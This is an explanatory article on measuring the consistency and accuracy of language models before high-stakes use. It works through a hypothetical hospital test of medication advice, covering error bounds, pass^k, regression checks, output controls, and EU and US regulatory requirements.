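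Coding agents can fail just as consistently. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five fixes failed. Mehta reports that the failed fixes for a bug were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, and concludes that the agent misreads the bug the same way each time. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code.

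A further result suggests that choosing the most consistent model could mean more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models check their own output and measured how often the check confirmed that the output met the criterion the model had been given. Models with higher confirmation rates also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This is a correlation across only ten models, and it concerns agreement between a model's output and its check of that output rather than between repeated answers.

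### When a repeatable error is easier to handle

A repeatable error does have advantages. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents with equal accuracy, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. They prefer the first because engineers can debug its failures or keep it away from those tasks. If the hospital's system always underrated patients with missing insurance records, an engineer could reproduce the fault, and staff could rate those patients themselves until it was fixed.

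This works only if someone learns the right answer. The hospital would, because nausea after surgery shows within a day, and a pattern among the affected patients would show up in the records. The bank might never find out, because it doesn't lend to the people it rejects and so can't see which of them would have repaid. A systematic error could continue for years.

The affected cases must also have something recognisable in common. Even a fault that is easy to find may be hard to fix. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% when Mehta told it to explain each bug before changing any code, and to 44.0% when the instruction was instead to write a failing test first.

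When nobody can check the answers independently, errors that vary between runs are easier to manage if the system can run several times. Disagreement between the answers gives some warning, and a majority vote removes many of the mistakes. These errors are harder to manage when each case gets only one run, because a user can't tell which answers are wrong and an engineer may be unable to reproduce them.

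### What a contradiction reveals

Inconsistency is informative because two contradictory answers can't both be right. If two runs contradict each other on some share of questions, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so:

`average error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2`

In Suzuki's test on medical device documents, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different labels for the same prompt 8% of the time. If each prompt had only one correct label, at least one label in each differing pair was wrong, so at least 4% of all the labels were wrong. This minimum can be calculated without an expert checking the documents, but the true error rate could be much higher. When two runs always agree, the minimum is 0%, which is not evidence that the labels are correct.

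In practice, the warning is often much stronger than this minimum. In the finance study by Zhang and colleagues, the models were wrong on about 34% of the items with inconsistent answers and 6% of those with consistent ones. Keeping only the consistent items would have cut the overall error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar gap in agents that looked up answers to 200 questions, with ten runs per question. Across four models, accuracy was 82–87% on questions where an agent used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where it used four or more. Harder questions cause both more variation and more errors, which explains part of the gap, but the link remained for three of the four models after Mehta controlled for difficulty.

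Disagreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing one. GPT-5 was right 79.6% of the time in a single run and 80.1% with a vote across three runs. When it answered only if all three runs agreed, 88.1% of its answers were right, but it answered just 55% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one percentage point from the same rule, because its runs often gave the same wrong answer. Mehta's scoring also counted some correct answers as wrong because of trivial differences in spelling, such as "and" for "&".

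Temperature 0 can remove this warning and leave the error in place. In the earlier dose example, a doctor who asked five times at temperature 1 would have a 91% chance of getting both "yes" and "no", which would be a reason to check further. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the doctor would get the same answer all five times.

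## What to measure before relying on a model in a high-stakes workflow

A stable answer can still be wrong, so a useful test repeats a prompt, varies its wording, and compares the replies with answers that experts have already agreed on.

In a hypothetical hospital, nurses want to ask a model whether a patient should keep taking a medicine before an operation. The model reads the patient's record and answers "stop", "continue" or "ask the pharmacist", with a number of days where needed and a short explanation. To test the model, the hospital asks about 200 patients, wording each question five ways and sending each wording five times, for a total of 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 calls.

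### Deciding which differences matter

Before anyone sees a reply, the hospital should write down which differences between two replies count. Here, differences in the action, the number of days or any warning the patient must act on count, but differences in phrasing don't. Similarly, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) doesn't require a model's runs in a controlled business process to be technically identical, as long as they don't differ in "process-relevant properties". If another program reads the reply, the reply's exact format is one of those properties.

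The hospital also needs to grade errors by how much harm they could cause. A needless referral to the pharmacist means an extra phone call, and stopping a blood thinner a day late may delay the operation. Telling the patient to keep taking it could cause dangerous bleeding. The hospital can then set a limit for each grade, such as serious errors affecting fewer than 1% of patients. If it sets the limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever error rates it found.

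### Choosing patients and wordings

Real records are better than invented ones because they have the gaps and contradictions the model will encounter in use. But a random sample would contain few of the most dangerous cases. If one patient in 20 takes a blood thinner, a random sample of 200 would include only about ten who do. The hospital therefore picks 60 patients on blood thinners and 140 others.

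The overall score depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the model is wrong about 8 of the 60 patients on blood thinners and 4 of the other 140, which is 12 errors in 200, or 94% accuracy. In everyday use only 5% of patients take blood thinners, so the expected accuracy is 0.95 × 136/140 + 0.05 × 52/60, or 96.6%. The model is wrong about 13% of the patients on blood thinners, but neither overall figure shows this, so the hospital should report accuracy for the two groups separately.

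Two pharmacists write the correct answers independently and settle any disagreements before the test. Mistakes in an answer key distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). When the Princeton team removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service test, almost every AI agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

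If the hospital adjusts its instructions to the model, it should do so using cases from patients who are not in the test set. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists tuning and testing on the same cases among the most common and consequential mistakes.

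The five wordings should sound like something a nurse would ask, so real questions from the wards are a good start, and a model can write more. In their October study, Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared more than 80% of its words with the original, since near-copies test very little. They used different models to write the paraphrases and to check their meaning.

The hospital has only 1,000 questions, so a pharmacist can read them all. For the blood thinner warfarin, "Should she stop her warfarin?" and "Can she keep taking her warfarin?" are a fair pair, as long as the scoring compares the recommended action and not the words "yes" and "no". "Can she keep taking her warfarin until the day before?" is a different question, so it doesn't belong in the set.

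### Sending the calls

The test has to use the same service, hidden instructions and settings, including temperature, that the nurses will use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, so results from one provider may not apply to another.

The five repeats should fall at different times, such as a Monday morning, a weekday night and a weekend, because server load affects the output. The date can matter too. *Dating the Model* (2026), a study of hidden dates in the instructions that models receive, found identical outputs across runs when the date stayed fixed. Each session should include all five wordings, because otherwise the effects of server load could be mistaken for effects of wording.

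Every repeated call must also start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for repeated trials assume that earlier attempts don't change the outside world. This is easy to arrange when a model only answers a question, but harder when it acts as an agent. If an agent's first attempt cancels a patient's appointment, the second attempt is a different task because the appointment no longer exists.

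For each call, the hospital stores the full prompt and reply, the time, the provider, the model version, the settings and the version of its own code. It does a small trial run first, because a badly formatted record could otherwise spoil all 5,000 calls.

### Five separate scores

The hospital can now calculate five scores:

- Text agreement: the share of the 1,000 questions that got five identical replies (TARr@5).
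- Consistency across repeats: the share of the 1,000 questions whose five replies gave the same advice.
- Consistency across wordings: the share of the 200 patients whose most common advice was the same in all five wordings.
- Correctness: the share of the 5,000 replies that matched the pharmacists' answer.
- Severity: the number of patients who got at least one serious error, and the number of replies that contained one.

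A program can compare the actions and the days, but a person or a judge model has to compare the warnings. If the hospital uses a judge model, it should check a sample of the model's verdicts against human ones.

Here are three results the hospital might get. In each of them 300 of the 5,000 replies are wrong:

| Where the 300 errors fall | Correct | Same text | Same advice across repeats | Same advice across wordings | Patients with all 25 replies right |
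|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 patients, every reply | 94% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 60 patients, all five repeats of one wording | 94% | 95% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 60 patients, one repeat of every wording | 94% | 45% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the remedies differ. If the model is always wrong about the same 12 patients, repeating the question or taking a vote won't help. Someone has to find out what those patients have in common. If their records lack a kidney test, for example, the hospital can supply the result or send all such patients to the pharmacist.

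If the errors come from one wording, such as "Is it OK for her to keep taking it?", the hospital can replace free typing with a form that always produces a wording that worked. This works only if the same wording failed for all 60 patients. If each wording failed for a different 12, any form would fix the errors for 48 patients but give the wrong answer every time for the other 12. Asking in all five wordings and taking the majority answer would work in either case.

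If the errors are scattered across the repeats, the natural remedy is to take a majority vote over several replies. Suppose each reply about those 60 patients has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, and all wrong replies give the same answer. A majority vote over five new replies would then be wrong about 6% of the time for those patients, and the error rate over all 200 patients would fall from 6% to about 1.7%. The hospital could also refer a patient to the pharmacist whenever two replies disagree.

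Text agreement wouldn't help anyone choose among these remedies, because it is highest in the row where changes in wording cause the problem and lowest in the row where answers agree perfectly across repeats and wordings. It does matter if the hospital has to reproduce a stored reply exactly.

Errors need to be counted by severity because the table gives them all equal weight. Three hundred needless referrals would be a nuisance, but 25 replies telling one patient to continue warfarin could be fatal.

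Average accuracy does not show how consistently real models answer each question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, describes two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual questions more consistently in the set about simple tables than in the set about logical validity. Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that each model answered correctly in every wording. They compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other, and in 40 pairs the more accurate model had the lower count. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40.

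### Why 5,000 calls are not 5,000 cases

Suppose the hospital finds no serious errors at all. How low must the true rate be? If a fraction p of all patients would fail the test, the chance that n independent patients all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%, so the hospital can claim "below 1%" but nothing stronger. Claiming "below 0.1%" would take 3,000 clean cases. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 475 cases to claim "below 1%".

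Even a perfect result would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5% for the 60 patients on blood thinners and below about 2.1% for the other 140. It would not show that the model meets the hospital's 1% limit.

Putting n = 5,000 into the formula gives a bound of 0.06%, which is too low because the 25 replies about each patient share the same record, the same medicine and the same gaps in the model's knowledge. If the model misreads a record once, it will probably misread it again. More replies can uncover rare lapses on these patients, but they can't show how the model would handle a patient with a different illness. Likewise, the 5,400 replies that Dalla Pria and colleagues collected covered only 15 questions.

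Repeated calls are still useful. If the model gives wrong advice about a patient in one reply out of ten, a single call has a 10% chance of revealing the error, five calls have a 41% chance, and 25 have a 93% chance. If all 25 replies are right for every patient, the bound applies to the stricter requirement that a patient gets no wrong reply in 25 attempts.

The same problem affects the margin of error on accuracy. Treating the 5,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 5,000), or 0.34 percentage points. If the errors are 12 patients who are always wrong, there are really only 200 observations and the standard error is 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is then about 90.7% to 97.3%, instead of 93.3% to 94.7%. When 60 patients each have five wrong replies, the correct standard error is about 0.65 points. (These figures ignore the deliberate oversampling of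 patients on blood thinners.)

An interval clustered by case allows for this automatically. A program draws 200 patients at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all 25 replies each time a patient is drawn. The program calculates the accuracy, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, uses this method on 507 tasks, keeping the 20 attempts at each task together. With 60 blood-thinner patients, the hospital should draw from the two groups separately.

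This method fails when there are no errors, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval has no width. The textbook formula, a normal-curve approximation, fails in the same way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. With few or no failures, an exact calculation like the one behind 3/n is safer.

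Results for different patients may also be correlated. If 50 patients come from one clinic that leaves out doses, the model will tend to fail on them together, so the hospital should resample whole clinics rather than individual patients. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) handles such layers by tracing uncertainty through attempts, tasks and scenarios.

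For a fixed number of calls, testing more patients is usually more useful than adding repeats. The same 5,000 calls could cover 1,000 patients in five wordings once each, and finding no failures would lower the bound from 1.5% to 0.3%. But pharmacists would have to write 1,000 answers instead of 200, and nobody could separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of which brands models recommend, describes five repeats of one prompt as common practice and measures the sources of variation separately.

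A rough first estimate requires less testing. Faghih and colleagues asked only half of the questions, in two wordings each, which takes as many model calls as an ordinary test. On all but the smallest question set, this estimated average success across wordings about as precisely as the ordinary test estimated accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests estimating the effect of nondeterminism from the token probabilities in a single run, since the text can change where two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. This method requires a service that provides the probabilities, and it can't detect wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability.

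### Success on every attempt

Accuracy describes a single call. If nurses ask about the same patient at admission, on the day before surgery and again that morning, all three replies have to be right. Researchers call the probability of success on all k attempts pass^k, which is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts.

For a case with c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is:

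`pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)`

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts. Of these, 126 exclude the failure, so pass^5 is 0.5, which means that an agent that looks 90% reliable on a task has only an even chance of succeeding in all five attempts.

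Raising a measured success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives an estimate of 0.59 for pass^5, the probability that five runs all succeed. On average this method overestimates pass^5, because a measured rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

The hospital should apply the formula to each patient and then average the results. Raising the overall accuracy of 94% to the fifth power would give 73%, but if 12 of the 200 patients always get wrong advice and the other 188 always get correct advice, pass^5 is 94%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes the related point that raising accuracy to a power is valid only if attempts are independent.

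It also matters whether the attempts use the same wording. When one wording causes all the errors, a nurse who picks a wording at random and repeats it five times gets five right answers 94% of the time, but five nurses who each use a different wording all get right answers only 70% of the time.

*Bank-World* (2026) gave agents 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one of its settings, the agent using a Gemini model solved more tasks at least once, but the agent using Claude Opus was far more dependable:

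| Model | At least one success in 8 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 68% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |

Claude Opus succeeded all eight times on six tasks and Gemini on none. With only 25 tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* found a similar pattern in a larger test of recent models. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single attempt, at 58.3%, but second for pass^20, at 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. The paper calls its method a plug-in estimate, which normally means raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts would then score 0.36, whereas the counting formula would score it 0.

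A low pass^k can come from failures on some attempts or on every attempt, so pass@k is worth reporting alongside it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, reports that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one type of decision, and that these failures recur across attempts.

Faghih and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds when failures are easy to detect and retry, as with code that has good tests, and whether every attempt succeeds when failures may go unnoticed. The hospital needs the second measure, pass^k, because nurses can't tell from a reply that it is wrong.

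### Comparing a new version with the old one

As in any regression test, the hospital first needs to know how much the current version's results vary between runs. Suppose it runs the whole test twice on that version, and the most common advice differs for 6 of the 200 patients. If a new version's most common advice differs from the old one's for 9 patients, the update may have had little effect, but a difference for 40 patients means it has clearly changed the advice.

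The next step is to count improvements and losses separately. Suppose the new version corrects the advice for 14 patients and introduces errors for 5 others. Accuracy rises by 4.5 points, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. A pharmacist should read the five new errors regardless of the statistics, since one of them might involve warfarin.

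Such losses are common even when a model improves overall. When Faghih and colleagues compared smaller and larger models on school mathematics, the larger models answered more wordings correctly for 24% of the problems and fewer for 5%, on average. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU exam questions by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording by 4.4 points.

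### Controls and their limits

Once the model is in use, the hospital can pin a version by requesting a dated model name instead of "the latest". This prevents announced upgrades from changing the advice, but it doesn't prevent unannounced changes, and it works only until the provider retires the version.

Storing every output gives investigators a record after an accident. A response cache also returns the stored reply whenever the same request arrives again, so identical questions get identical answers even if the model samples at random. But if the first reply is the one wrong answer in five, every nurse who later asks the same question gets it too. The cache doesn't help when a question is reworded. The software must also treat an updated patient record as a new request, or it will return advice based on old blood tests.

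Deterministic serving repeats outputs exactly without storing replies, but it is somewhat slower and works only where the hospital or its supplier controls the hardware. Processing one request at a time is a slower alternative, which zansara recommends in *Setting the temperature to zero* as a way to keep batches stable. Neither method makes the model answer reworded questions consistently or corrects its mistakes.

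Output checks are programs that screen each reply before anyone acts on it. One rule could block any reply that names a medicine missing from the patient's record, and another could send every reply about a blood thinner to the pharmacist. These checks catch only the problems that someone thought to write a rule for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline, and notes that it does not measure how good those checks were. The paper advises reporting coverage for each type of requirement, because thousands of easy format checks can hide one missing dose check.

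Human review can catch errors that no rule anticipated, provided the reviewer has enough time and information to judge independently. If pharmacists caught 80% of the wrong replies, an error rate of 6% would fall to 1.2%. The hospital should measure the actual catch rate by adding replies with known errors to the review queue and removing them before they reach a patient. Reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the planted errors shouldn't be much more frequent than real ones.

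The hospital should retest whenever the model, the prompt or the record format changes. Because a provider may change something without notice, the hospital could also run a small fixed set of cases every week. But if it keeps using those cases to adjust the prompt, the results on them will gradually become a poor guide to how well the model handles new patients.

### What to report

Researchers who use models to produce data face a similar problem, because their readers can't see how much the results would change in another run. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, propose a reporting standard for articles and their replication packages (the accompanying data and code), with guidance for authors and data editors. Like Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, they treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution.

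Besides sampling, rounding and silent updates, expert routing can make outputs vary. In models where only some components, called experts, process each token, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. A useful report should therefore give the temperature, the exact model version, the dates of the calls, the number of repeats and, for a locally run model, the hardware and software.

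Coqueret and colleagues had models classify the sentiment of company filings, then traced how variation in the results affected a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another. Random errors in a score normally weaken the estimated relationship. If a fifth of the variation in a sentiment score is random noise, a simple regression of share prices on that score will estimate the effect at only about 80% of its true size. Averaging five independent runs would raise this to about 95%.

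*Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility* (Wang and Wang, 2025) reports that combining three to five runs greatly improved consistency on finance and accounting tasks. In simulations, statistical conclusions drawn from the outputs were robust to the remaining variation, so the risk that researchers could run a model repeatedly and report only the result they liked was fairly low.

However, averaging doesn't remove errors that every run shares. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show on three datasets that the choice of measurement method can reverse the sign of a regression result. A researcher could repeat either method many times and get a steady answer.

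Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) make eight recommendations in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. They ask for versions and settings, the complete prompt design, logs of the interactions, validation against human judgement and a comparison with an open model, which other researchers can keep a copy of after a commercial one disappears. In *Reproducibility in an AI World*, Vilhuber recommends preserving both the adapted model and the data it produced, so that later researchers can at least rerun the analysis on the same data.

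*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) proposes "ε-reproducibility" as an alternative to exact repetition. The symbol ε usually stands for a small tolerance. The paper notes that economists have long used data collected by research assistants, who wouldn't produce exactly the same dataset twice either.

### What regulators ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Princeton urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to add tests with reworded prompts. The international network's guide also recommends several trials per question.

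Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The consistency requirement applies to performance rather than wording, so a system could word every reply differently and still comply. A system that repeats the same wrong answer could fail on accuracy. The article sets no numerical threshold, but providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

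These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI embedded in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply.

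Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design medical software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". It lists repeatability and reliability separately but doesn't specify how many repeats or wordings to test. Software that advises on an individual patient's treatment, like the invented hospital's tool, will often count as a medical device.

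The US Food and Drug Administration allows medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and the tests each change must pass. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hosted model that its provider may alter without notice is hard to cover in such a plan, because the manufacturer can't describe or test a change it doesn't know about.
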